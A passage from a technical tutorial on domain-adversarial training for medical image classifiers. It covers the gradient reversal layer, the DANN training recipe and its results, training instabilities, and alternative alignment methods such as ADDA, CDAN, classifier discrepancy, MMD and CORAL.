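6. Look for features that predict the label differently in each domain, such as a machine reserved for the sickest patients at one hospital. These are what allow an encoder to match the domains while swapping the classes.
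7. Label a small random sample of target films and keep it out of training. With 100 films and a true error rate near 20%, the estimate is accurate to within about 8 percentage points. That is too coarse to choose between two similar models, but it will reveal swapped classes or a 30-point loss from label shift.
8. If no target films exist, use at least two sources, and write down why the target should differ from them in the same ways as they differ from one another. Then hold out each source in turn to see whether aligning the others helps on it. With only two sources this leaves one for training and nothing to align, so the test needs at least three.

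## Building a network that hides the domain

A hospital that still wants to hide the domain after these checks needs an ordinary classifier with one extra branch. Ganin and colleagues named this design the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). Any deep-learning library provides almost all the parts.

### Three networks and one objective

The encoder $f$ and label predictor $h$ are the same as in ordinary training. The extra branch is the domain classifier $c$, which outputs $q$, the estimated probability that a film came from the target. Each film's domain label $d$ is 0 for a source film and 1 for a target film.

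The label predictor and the domain classifier both use the standard loss for classification, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. For the domain classifier this is

$$\ell_{\text{domain}}=-d\log q-(1-d)\log(1-q)$$

Write $\theta_f$, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_c$ for the weights of the three networks. With $n$ source films and $n'$ target films, the full form of the objective is

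$$E(\theta_f,\theta_h,\theta_c)=\frac1n\sum_{\text{source}}\ell_{\text{label}}-\lambda\Big(\frac1n\sum_{\text{source}}\ell_{\text{domain}}+\frac1{n'}\sum_{\text{target}}\ell_{\text{domain}}\Big)$$

The domain loss has a separate average for each domain, so the two hospitals count equally even if one supplied ten times as many films. Training looks for a saddle point of $E$:

$$(\hat\theta_f,\hat\theta_h)=\arg\min_{\theta_f,\theta_h}E(\theta_f,\theta_h,\hat\theta_c),\qquad \hat\theta_c=\arg\max_{\theta_c}E(\hat\theta_f,\hat\theta_h,\theta_c)$$

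At a saddle point, changing the domain classifier alone can't lower its loss, and changing the encoder and label predictor alone can't lower $E$. Gradient methods only find a local version of this, where no small change helps. They take repeated steps with learning rate $\mu$. Writing $L_{\text{label}}$ and $L_{\text{domain}}$ for the losses on the current batch of films, the steps are:

$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\Big(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial\theta_f}\Big)$$

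$$\theta_h\leftarrow\theta_h-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial\theta_h},\qquad \theta_c\leftarrow\theta_c-\mu\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial\theta_c}$$

The minus sign before $\lambda$ in the encoder's update is the only difference from training an ordinary network with two outputs. With a plus sign, the encoder would help the domain classifier, and the features of the two hospitals would move apart.

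Raising the domain loss brings the domains together only if the domain classifier is good. For a fixed encoder, the best possible classifier gives a film with features $z$ a probability $p_S(z)/(p_S(z)+p_T(z))$ of coming from the source, a formula that *FAST-CAD* (2025) uses in its analysis of a network for diagnosing strokes. If the domains match, this is one half for every film, and the loss per film is $\ln 2\approx0.693$. In general, the best classifier's loss per film on an equal mixture of the domains is

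$$\ln 2-D_{JS}\big(p_S(z),p_T(z)\big)$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence in nats. An encoder that raises this loss therefore reduces the divergence. A weaker classifier has a higher loss than this formula gives, so its loss, like the proxy distance, can understate how far apart the domains are.

### The gradient reversal layer

Deep-learning libraries train a network by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from a single loss to compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every weight. An optimizer then adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss. The DANN updates don't fit this scheme, because the domain classifier's weights have to change to reduce the domain loss while the encoder's weights change to increase it.

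Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer has no weights to train. It passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back:

$$R_\lambda(z)=z,\qquad \frac{dR_\lambda}{dz}=-\lambda I$$

No true function has both properties, but backpropagation never checks that they are consistent. The programmer gives the library the sum of the two losses,

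$$\tilde E=L_{\text{label}}\big(h(f(x)),y\big)+L_{\text{domain}}\big(c(R_\lambda(f(x))),d\big)$$

and runs ordinary gradient descent on it. The domain classifier comes after the layer, so its own weights receive the normal gradient. The encoder comes before the layer and receives the reversed one. In this version $\lambda$ affects only the encoder, and the domain classifier learns at full speed.

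The sign before $L_{\text{domain}}$ must be a plus. The matching formula in the later paper by Ganin and colleagues has a minus, which contradicts that paper's own update rules. Code that implemented the formula as printed would train the domain classifier to be wrong and the encoder to separate the domains.

*Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) still describes the standard method as a single backward pass instead of alternating updates. However, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which defends language models against jailbreaks, found that alternating phases worked better than gradient reversal, possibly because the gradient sizes that suit the classifier and the main network vary inversely.

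### One update by hand

The smallest possible example has one weight in the encoder, one in the domain classifier, and no label predictor. The feature is $z=wx$, and the domain classifier outputs $q=\sigma(uz)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. Both weights start at 1. The data are one source example at $x=-1$ and one target example at $x=1$.

| Quantity | Source, $x=-1$ | Target, $x=1$ |
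| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature $z=wx$ | −1 | 1 |
| Estimated probability of target, $q$ | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Domain loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Gradient in $z$, which is $(q-d)u$ | 0.269 | −0.269 |
| Gradient in $w$, which is $(q-d)ux$ | −0.269 | −0.269 |

The gradient of the summed domain loss in $w$ is therefore about −0.538. Ordinary descent with a step of 0.1 gives

$$w\leftarrow1-0.1\times(-0.538)=1.054$$

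which moves the features to −1.054 and 1.054, further apart than before. With a gradient reversal layer and $\lambda=1$, the encoder receives +0.538 instead:

$$w\leftarrow1-0.1\times0.538=0.946$$

The features move closer together, to −0.946 and 0.946. The gradient in $u$ is also −0.538, and it doesn't pass through the layer, so $u$ rises to 1.054. The product $uw$, which determines the loss, falls only from 1 to 0.997. The encoder has brought the domains closer, but the domain classifier has become steeper, which offsets nearly all of the effect on the loss.

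This example also makes a good test of new code. If $w$ rises after the first step, there is a sign error.

### The training recipe

Ganin and colleagues used nearly the same procedure for all their image classification experiments:

1. Choose the layer where the domain classifier attaches. For photographs of office objects, they used a 256-unit layer near the end of AlexNet, an image network that had already been trained on a large collection. For matching pedestrians between cameras, they attached it earlier, directly after the convolutional layers. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest choosing the layer by comparing the average features of the two domains.
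2. Build the domain classifier. Theirs usually had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. For the experiment on plain MNIST digits they used one layer of 100 units to save time.
3. Fill half of each batch with source images and half with target images. Their batches had 128 images. An even split also keeps the curves easy to read, because a domain classifier that has learned nothing is right half the time.
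4. Set the optimizer. They used stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each step over into the next. The learning rate was $0.01/(1+10p)^{0.75}$, where $p$ is the fraction of training completed, so it fell from 0.01 to about 0.0017.
5. Raise $\lambda$ from 0 towards 1 during training, but only for the encoder. The domain classifier's own update keeps a weight of 1 throughout, so that it learns as fast as the label predictor.
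6. Discard the domain classifier when training ends. The encoder and label predictor are the finished model.

The schedule for the invariance weight is

$$\lambda(p)=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1$$

The schedule gives 0 at the start, 0.46 at $p=0.1$ and 0.99 at $p=0.5$, so the second half of training runs at nearly full strength. It starts at zero because an untrained domain classifier gives a noisy signal. The classifier's early gradients reflect its random starting weights more than any difference between the hospitals, and training the encoder on them would change its features for no purpose. Ganin and colleagues did not tune this schedule, although they tuned the learning rate to give low error on the source. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* uses a similar ramp from 0 to 1. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for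 Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) uses the same formula to adapt a brain-scan reconstruction network from adults to newborns.

The choice of size for the domain classifier has limited support. Ganin and colleagues call their choice arbitrary and say that tuning it might improve the results, while the newborn-scan network has only one hidden layer. In theory, the domain classifier should at least be able to represent disagreements between pairs of label predictors, because the bound depends on how often they disagree. Ganin and Lempitsky describe one that certainly could, made of two copies of the label predictor followed by a small network that detects when their answers differ, but they used simpler domain classifiers in their experiments.

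### What the original experiments found

The first demonstration used points in a plane, with two classes that formed interlocking crescents. The target data was the same pattern rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source data correctly but made mistakes on the target data, while the domain-adversarial network classified both perfectly.

The main image experiments used digits and traffic signs. MNIST-M draws each MNIST digit by inverting the colour photograph behind its strokes. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and GTSRB contains photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. The synthetic sources were about 500,000 images of numbers made from computer fonts and 100,000 computer-made signs. Target accuracies, in percent, were:

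| Source and target | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial | Trained on labelled target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
| Synthetic digits to SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

The last column shows how well the same network performs when it has target labels, which serves as a ceiling. Hiding the domain nearly matched that performance for synthetic digits but fell far short of it for the other three pairs.

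These were strong results in 2015, but the exact size of the gains is uncertain. Ganin and Lempitsky had earlier reported somewhat different numbers for the same four tasks. In their table, ordinary training scored 57.5% on MNIST-M instead of 52.3%, and the gain on the SVHN-to-MNIST task was 12 points instead of 19. Neither table shows how much results varied across repeated runs.

The method also failed to improve transfer from MNIST to SVHN, where a network trained on MNIST without it reaches about 25% accuracy. Ganin and colleagues point out that SVHN is much more varied than MNIST. A network trained on SVHN already gives the two collections partly overlapping features, which adversarial training can build on, while a network trained on MNIST separates them strongly.

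On the office photographs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 73.0% with product pictures from Amazon's website as the source and webcam images as the target. The two easier pairs used webcam images and images from a better camera. Ordinary training already scored 96.1% and 97.8% on them, and the gains were 0.3 and 1.4 points. In all three cases, target accuracy declined slightly late in training while source accuracy kept rising. The decline was much worse without the domain classifier, so Ganin and colleagues conclude that the method also works as a regularizer, meaning that it reduces overfitting.

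The gains on text were much smaller. The task was to classify Amazon reviews as favourable or unfavourable, with four kinds of product as domains, giving twelve source-target pairs. The networks had one hidden layer and trained on 2,000 labelled source reviews, and the adversarial network also used 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. It was more accurate than the ordinary network on nine pairs, less accurate on two and equal on one, with an average gain of 0.2 percentage points. With 3,000 to 6,000 test reviews per pair, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.6 to 0.8 points. Only two of the twelve differences exceed one point, and one of those is a loss (books to electronics, 74.7% to 73.3%). Ganin and colleagues report a probability of 0.87 that their method is better than the ordinary network across the pairs, which is fairly weak evidence.

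Ganin and colleagues also ran both networks on features from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns by restoring corrupted inputs. The average gain rose to about one point. The autoencoder itself improved transfer even though it made the domains easier to tell apart, as measured by the proxy distance. They acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory. The bound allows this, however, because better features can also lower the source error and the joint error.

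### A domain classifier that is too weak or too strong

The gains above depend on successful training, and the method has a reputation for instability. The curves to watch are the label loss on held-out source films and the domain loss for each film. Ganin and Lempitsky found that adaptation usually succeeded when source error was low and the domain classifier's error was high. That pattern is encouraging, but a weak domain classifier or an encoder that swaps the classes also produces it.

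If the domain loss stays near 0.693 from the first batches, before $\lambda$ has had time to grow, the domain classifier is probably too weak, though the domains may already match. One can find out which by keeping the classifier attached but blocking its gradient from reaching the encoder, as Ganin and colleagues did for comparison in the crescents experiment, and then trying a larger classifier. If the larger classifier's loss falls well below 0.693, the original missed a difference between the domains. The remedy is more units, a higher learning rate or several classifier updates for each encoder update.

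Small design choices in the domain classifier can matter a great deal. In *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with CDAN, a variant in which the domain classifier also receives the label predictor's output. Their implementation averaged 68.4% on Office-Home, compared with 63.8% in the original publication. This 4.6-point difference is larger than the gains from many published refinements of the method. They attribute it to the domain classifier's use of batch normalization, which rescales features within each batch.

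A domain classifier that is too strong causes the opposite problem, vanishing gradients. The domain loss falls close to zero and stays there even as $\lambda$ rises, while the label loss looks just as it would in ordinary training. In the two-example case, suppose $u$ has reached 10 while $w$ is still 1. The classifier is then almost certain of both answers, and the loss per example is about 0.00005. The gradient in $w$ is

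$$-2\,\sigma(-10)\times10\approx-0.0009$$

which is about 600 times smaller than when $u$ was 1. The domains are as far apart as before, but the encoder receives almost no signal to bring them together.

One remedy is to replace the reversed gradient by training the encoder to minimize the domain loss with the domain labels swapped, which penalizes it heavily when the classifier is confidently right. In the example, this gives a gradient of about 20 instead of 0.0009, in the direction that shrinks $w$. The step size then has to be smaller, because a step size of 0.1 would take $w$ from 1 to −1 and only exchange the positions of the two domains. Ganin and Lempitsky tried swapped labels and saw no significant improvement, so this is worth trying only if the curves show that gradients have vanished.

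A confident domain classifier is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose $u$ is still 10 and a target example appears at $x=-1$, where only source examples should be. The classifier is almost certain that the example comes from the source, so the example contributes a gradient of 10 in $w$, while a typical example contributes less than 0.0005. After reversal, an update with step size 0.1 doubles $w$, and this one example pushes the domains further apart. Such events appear in the training curves as sudden spikes in the domain loss, often with a jump in the label loss just afterwards.

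The usual protection is gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a fixed limit. In *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS*, Jung and Kim (2020) trained a speech synthesizer to keep the speaker's identity out of its representation of the text, and clipped gradients at 0.1. They adopted clipping from earlier speech research where this problem had occurred, and did not report a run without it.

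Softer domain labels can keep the classifier from becoming so confident. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*, attribute the instability mostly to overconfident domain classifiers and errors in the domain labels. They replace the labels 0 and 1 with values in between. If the labels are 0.1 and 0.9, for example, confidence above 90% doesn't lower the classifier's loss. They report more stable training and better results, especially when many domain labels are wrong. That could happen when hospitals exchange films and the archive records the wrong origin.

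### Why training can go in circles

Training can also fail when neither network is too strong. If the two-example case continues with both weights updated together at each step, the result is as follows:

| Step | $w$ | $u$ | Distance between the domains | Domain loss per example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.313 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 0.371 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 1.45 | 0.02 | 0.685 |
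| 18 | −1.02 | 1.13 | 2.05 | 1.427 |
| 24 | −1.61 | 0.00 | 3.23 | 0.695 |

By step 12 the domains have nearly merged, as intended. But $u$ is still large, so the encoder keeps moving in the same direction and passes through zero. By step 18 the domains have swapped places, and the classifier gets both examples wrong. Training then undoes the classifier's rule, and at step 24 it can't distinguish the domains at all, even though they are further apart than at the start.

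The domain loss is close to 0.693 at both step 12 and step 24, so distinguishing success from complete failure requires looking at how the loss changes over time, not just at one value. A loss that settles near 0.693 may mean that the domains match, whereas one that swings above and below it means that the two networks are still adjusting to each other's changes. A loss well above 0.693 is a particularly clear sign of this, because a classifier that ignored its input and always answered one half would have a lower loss.

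Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, explain this by treating the encoder, label predictor and domain classifier as players in a game. In ordinary training every weight moves downhill on the same loss. Gradient reversal makes the players' losses conflict, and the combined motion can include rotation. Close to a solution, eigenvalues $a\pm ib$ describe this motion, where a negative $a$ pulls the weights towards the solution and $b$ is the speed of rotation. When rotation is stronger than the pull, gradient descent settles only if

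$$\mu<\frac{-2a}{b^2-a^2}$$

In the two-example case, $a$ is zero at the point where both weights are zero, so training can't settle there at any learning rate. Acuna and colleagues give a three-weight example in which $a=-3$ and $b$ is about 99. Training can settle in that example, but only if the learning rate is below about 0.0006 by their formula (the paper prints 0.0062). A learning rate that suits ordinary training may therefore be too high once the adversary is attached, so lowering it is the first remedy to try.

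The second is to change the optimizer. When Acuna and colleagues compared optimizers on handwritten digits, Adam, a popular one that adapts the step size for each weight, was the least stable and diverged at learning rates above 0.001. Plain gradient descent was the most stable of the standard optimizers.

Acuna and colleagues also propose a better way to take each step. Their method makes a trial step, computes the gradients there, returns to the starting point and then moves using the average of the old and new gradients. This is a second-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard way to follow curved paths accurately. On the synthetic-to-real VisDA task, it raised DANN's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. It needs a second gradient computation but took less than twice as long per step. The new method also ran with a higher learning rate and larger batches, which may explain some of the gain, although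 they had tuned the baseline thoroughly. They chose the settings for their digit experiments by target accuracy, which a practitioner without target labels could not do.

### Smoothing only the label loss

Rangwani and colleagues study the instability through the label loss. A minimum of the loss is sharp if small changes to the network's weights raise the loss a lot, and smooth if they barely affect it. They found that Adam led to sharper minima of the label loss than stochastic gradient descent, and that sharper minima went with higher target error. This is a second reason to avoid Adam here. They conjecture that a smooth label loss also makes the adversarial part of the objective easier to minimize steadily.

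Their remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimization, an existing technique for ordinary training. At each step it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the label loss at the current weights $\theta$.
2. Move the weights a short distance $\rho$ uphill, to $\theta+\rho\,\nabla L_{\text{label}}/\lVert\nabla L_{\text{label}}\rVert$.
3. Compute the gradient of the label loss there.
4. Return to $\theta$ and use that gradient for the update, together with the usual domain gradient.

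Weights in a sharp minimum get a large gradient in the third step and move away, while weights in a smooth minimum mostly stay where they are. The domain loss has to be left out of this treatment. Rangwani and colleagues tested each combination with CDAN on Office-Home, using artworks as the source and clip art as the target:

| Loss smoothed | Target accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 54.3 |
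| Label loss only | 55.7 |
| Domain loss only | 51.0 |
| Both | 54.9 |

Smoothing the domain loss made the domain classifier less accurate, so the encoder was trained with a poorer estimate of the distance between the domains. The result is direct evidence that a weaker adversary can reduce performance on the target domain, even though the domain loss looks better.

Smoothing the label loss improved DANN itself in all twelve comparisons that Rangwani and colleagues report. With ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the average gain was about 1 point on Office-Home and 1.9 on DomainNet, a larger collection. With a vision transformer, a newer architecture that tends to end up in sharper minima, it was 3.3 points on Office-Home. Smoothing adds one gradient computation per step and one setting, $\rho$. The best value of $\rho$ ranged from 0.005 to 0.05 across the three collections, and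 Rangwani and colleagues know of no automatic way to choose it.

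## Choosing what to align and how to measure the mismatch

Steadier training helps DANN meet its objective, but the objective itself may be wrong. DANN trains a single encoder to make the overall distribution of features the same at both hospitals. Later methods use a separate encoder for each domain, add the predicted diagnosis to the domain classifier's input, or measure the mismatch without a domain classifier.

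### One encoder or two

A shared encoder has to handle images from two domains with the same weights, and Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, argue that this can make the optimization poorly conditioned. Their method, ADDA, trains a separate encoder for the target:

1. Train a source encoder $f_S$ and a label predictor $h$ on labelled source films in the ordinary way, then freeze both.
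2. Copy the weights of $f_S$ into a new target encoder $f_T$.
3. Train a domain classifier $c$ to tell encoded source films from encoded target films, while training $f_T$ to make target features look like source features.
4. Diagnose target films with $h(f_T(x))$.

With $c$ giving the probability that a film came from the target, the losses in step 3 are

$$\min_c\ -\mathbb E_S\log\big(1-c(f_S(x))\big)-\mathbb E_T\log c(f_T(x)),\qquad \min_{f_T}\ -\mathbb E_T\log\big(1-c(f_T(x))\big)$$

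The encoder's loss uses swapped domain labels to counter vanishing gradients. Tzeng and colleagues note that this works well when only one distribution changes during training. If both change, as with a shared encoder, training can oscillate, because the domain classifier can reverse its predictions once the distributions match. For that case they describe an older alternative, the domain confusion loss $-\tfrac12\log c(z)-\tfrac12\log(1-c(z))$, which is lowest when the classifier assigns every film a probability of one half.

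ADDA leaves the source hospital's model unchanged, which is useful if that hospital already relies on it. But the target encoder is trained without labels, and Tzeng and colleagues warn that it may quickly learn a degenerate solution. They start it from the source weights to prevent this, but that doesn't always work. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the source encoder adds 1 to its inputs, so the copy sends target inputs to the interval from 2 to 3. The simplest way to match the source is to shift everything down by 2, which puts every target example in the wrong class.

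*Parameter Reference Loss for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes the same trade-off. A shared encoder helps preserve the model's ability to separate classes, which it learned from source labels, but limits how far the model can adapt to the target. Methods with independent encoders often do little to preserve that ability.

### Features alone or features with the predicted class

Matching the wrong classes is a risk for any adversary that sees only features. Zhang and Gao (2019), in *Transfer Adaptation Learning*, a survey of the field, name class misalignment as the main technical challenge for adversarial methods. The best-known response is the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN), which Long, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, built for problems with many classes. Its domain classifier receives every feature multiplied by every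 predicted class probability, an arrangement called the outer product:

$$\min_{f,h}\ \max_c\ \Big[L_{\text{label}}(f,h)-\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}\big(c(h(z)\otimes z)\big)\Big]$$

The earlier example with two machines shows what this adds. A lung shadow identifies the sick at both hospitals, but the source hospital sends sick patients to machine A and healthy ones to B, while the target hospital does the opposite. The machine's mark is 1 for A and −1 for B. An encoder that keeps only the mark is invariant, but it matches the source's sick patients with the target's healthy ones.

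Now suppose the encoder still keeps both features, and the label predictor reads the shadow with 90% confidence:

| Films | Mark | Predicted probability of sick, healthy | Mark times each probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source, sick | 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Source, healthy | −1 | 0.1, 0.9 | −0.1, −0.9 |
| Target, sick | −1 | 0.9, 0.1 | −0.9, −0.1 |
| Target, healthy | 1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 |

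Subtracting the second product from the first gives 0.8 for every source film and −0.8 for every target film. Even a linear domain classifier can now identify the hospital, so training pushes the encoder to drop the mark. Only the shadow remains, and it matches within each class.

A linear classifier given the features and the probabilities side by side could not separate the two hospitals, because no weighted sum of the mark and the probability does so. A deeper domain classifier could in principle learn to multiply the features by the probabilities. Long and colleagues tried the side-by-side approach on office photographs without success.

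However, the example assumes that the predictor uses the right feature. On source films, the mark is as accurate as the shadow. If the predictor uses the mark, every target prediction is wrong. Multiplying the shadow by those predictions then separates the hospitals in the same way, so CDAN pushes the encoder to drop the shadow.

Conditioning also adds no guarantee once the feature distributions match completely. The predictions are computed from the features, so if the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the pairs of features and predictions. If the encoder has already discarded the shadow, CDAN's adversary has nothing to detect. Conditioning does change which differences a practical domain classifier detects during training.

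Long and colleagues try to limit the damage from bad predictions by giving confident examples more weight. They multiply each example's domain loss by $1+e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of its predicted probabilities. A certain prediction gets a weight of 2. A completely uncertain one gets 1.5 with two classes, which is a mild correction, and about 1.02 with 65 classes. However many classes there are, a confident but wrong prediction still gets a weight close to 2.

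On Office-Home, which has 65 classes, they report an average accuracy of 57.6% for DANN, 63.8% for CDAN and 65.8% for CDAN with the weights. Part of such a gap can come from implementation, since Rangwani and colleagues got a higher score with CDAN.

Two practical points follow from the outer product. It is large: 256 features and 65 classes give 16,640 inputs. Above 4,096, Long and colleagues replace it with a random compression,

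$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,(R_z z)\odot(R_h h(z))$$

where $R_z$ and $R_h$ are random matrices that stay fixed during training, $d$ is the compressed size and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. On Office-31, a smaller collection, compression lowered the average from 87.7% to between 86.4% and 87.0%.

The outer product is also sensitive to label rates. With true labels in place of predictions, its average for class $k$ is $p(y=k)\,\mathbb E[z\mid y=k]$. The paper leaves out the factor $p(y=k)$. Two hospitals with the same feature distribution within each class still differ if one has more sick patients, so CDAN needs the class weights of Tachet des Combes and colleagues as much as DANN does.

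### Guessing the domain or disagreeing about the diagnosis

A domain classifier can find two hospitals indistinguishable while many target films lie close to the boundary between sick and healthy. Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, raise this objection, and add that matching two distributions completely is difficult when each domain has its own characteristics. They replace the domain classifier with two label predictors, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which share an encoder but start from different random weights. The discrepancy between their outputs for $K$ classes is

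$$d(p_1,p_2)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K|p_{1k}-p_{2k}|$$

If one predictor gives a film a 90% chance of pneumonia and the other 30%, the discrepancy is 0.6. Training repeats these steps:

1. Train the encoder and both predictors to classify source films correctly.
2. Freeze the encoder. Train the predictors to disagree as much as possible on target films while still classifying source films correctly.
3. Freeze the predictors. Train the encoder to reduce their disagreement on target films, several times per batch if necessary.

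The source loss in step 2 is essential. Without it, Saito and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly.

This procedure estimates the divergence in the Ben-David bound fairly directly. That divergence compares how often two classifiers disagree in each domain. Classifiers that are both accurate on the source rarely disagree there, so for such pairs the divergence is about twice their largest possible disagreement on the target. Saito and colleagues state that the simpler $\mathcal H$-divergence is an upper bound on this divergence, but it is a lower bound for any class that contains a constant classifier. A classifier disagrees with one that always answers "healthy" exactly when it answers "sick", so pairs of classifiers can detect every difference between domains that single classifiers can, and possibly more.

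In the two-machine example, step 2 can find one predictor that uses the shadow and another that uses the mark. Both are perfect on the source, but they disagree on every target film. The method can detect this ambiguity but can't resolve it, because the encoder can end the disagreement equally well by dropping either feature.

Unequal prevalence causes less trouble when mismatch is measured by the disagreement between two predictors than when it is measured by a domain classifier. Target features only have to fall where the predictors agree, regardless of how many fall on each side of the boundary. The discrepancy can therefore reach zero even if 80% of target patients are sick and only 50% of source patients are.

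*A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) questions the requirement that both predictors be accurate on the source. The true target labelling is unknown and may not resemble any predictor that meets this requirement, so the paper considers the method unlikely to suit very large shifts.

Yuchen Zhang and colleagues introduced a refinement in 2019, the margin disparity discrepancy. The proof of the bound only uses disagreements that involve the predictor actually in use, so searching over all pairs overstates the problem. Their method keeps one main predictor $h$ and trains an auxiliary predictor $h'$ to agree with it on the source and disagree on the target. Write $\hat y$ for the main predictor's answer and $h'_{\hat y}(z)$ for the probability that the auxiliary gives to it. In addition to the usual label loss, training uses

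$$\min_f\ \max_{h'}\ \gamma\,\mathbb E_S\big[\log h'_{\hat y}(z)\big]+\mathbb E_T\big[\log\big(1-h'_{\hat y}(z)\big)\big]$$

When the domains match, the best auxiliary gives the main predictor's answer a probability of $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, which is 50% for $\gamma=1$ and 80% for $\gamma=4$. A larger $\gamma$ therefore requires target films to lie further from the boundary.

### Adversary or fixed statistic

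A Wasserstein critic avoids the vanishing gradients that an overconfident domain classifier produces. It gives each film a score instead of a probability. Training raises the average target score as far above the average source score as possible while keeping the critic's slope at or below 1. The largest possible gap under this limit is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that features must move to turn one distribution into the other.

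In the earlier two-example case, the features are at $-w$ and $w$, so the distance is $2w$ and the encoder's gradient is 2 no matter how far apart the domains are. The overconfident classifier gave a gradient of about 0.0009. But the critic is still an adversary, and enforcing the slope limit requires an extra penalty and more computation.

A fixed formula removes the second player altogether. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar films are within each domain and across domains:

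$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(s,s')]+\mathbb E[k(t,t')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(s,t)],\qquad k(a,b)=e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the features of two source films, $t$ and $t'$ are those of two target films, and the kernel $k$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. If all source features are at −1, all target features are at 1, and the kernel width is $\sigma=1$, then MMD² is $2-2e^{-2}$, or about 1.73. At a distance of 10, MMD² is practically 2 and the gradient vanishes here too. A width of $\sigma=10$ would restore the gradient, so implementations often average the kernel over several widths.

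Correlation alignment, or CORAL, compares the covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$, which record how the $m$ features vary together in each domain:

$$L_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4m^2}\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2$$

The norm is the sum of squared entries. When the shadow and the mark are both coded as 1 or −1, their averages are the same at both hospitals, but their covariance is 1 at the source and −1 at the target. The CORAL loss is therefore 0.5, so it detects a difference that comparing averages would miss.

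However, this loss is zero when the domains differ only by a constant offset, and most of the scanner signal in the blood-cell images was such an offset. Tzeng and colleagues describe CORAL as matching means as well as covariances, so it is worth checking whether a particular implementation matches both.

Training is simpler without the adversary because all the weights minimize one loss. The two networks can't oscillate against each other, and there is no domain classifier to size or tune. The loss also measures the mismatch directly, whereas a domain loss near 0.693 can mean either that the features match or that the classifier is too weak to tell them apart. But the encoder only removes differences that the formula measures, while a domain classifier can learn to detect those that remain. MMD estimates from small batches are also noisy. A fixed statistic still compares the features without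 separating them by class, so unequal class prevalence and classes aligned with the wrong counterparts cause the same errors as in adversarial training.

### Several sources, with or without a target

With $K$ source hospitals, the domain classifier outputs one probability per hospital. The cross-entropy loss and gradient reversal layer stay the same. When the hospitals contribute equally and their feature distributions match, the classifier's lowest achievable loss is $\ln K$, or 1.10 for three hospitals.

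If target films are available, they can form one more class, which pushes the encoder to remove differences among the sources as well as between the sources and the target. *Mutual Learning Network for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) instead trains one subnetwork per source, each with its own conditional adversary against the target, so the sources don't have to match one another directly.

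With no target data, every film in training has a true diagnosis, so a class-conditional adversary no longer has to rely on predictions. Ya Li and colleagues proposed such a method in 2018, with a separate domain classifier $c^{(y)}$ for each class $y$. For a film from hospital $d$, the domain loss is

$$\sum_{y}\mathbb E\big[-\log c^{(y)}_d(z)\,\big|\,y\big]$$

Each classifier sees only patients with the same diagnosis, so it can't use differences in prevalence to identify the hospital. In the two-machine example, if both hospitals are labelled sources, the classifiers can also detect an encoder that keeps only the mark, because all sick patients have one mark at the first hospital and the other mark at the second. This method needs enough data for each diagnosis, and the Indiana films include only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to train a reliable domain classifier for that class.

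Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead requires the best label predictor on top of the representation to be the same in every source domain. It places no condition on how the features are distributed. The encoder may keep signs of age even if one hospital has older patients, provided that a given set of features implies the same diagnosis at every hospital. The two-machine encoder that keeps only the mark fails this test as well, because the mark means "sick" at one hospital and "healthy" at the other. The method needs labels from at least two domains, and label shift can still affect it when the classes overlap.

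### Gamma spectra: seven methods and five networks

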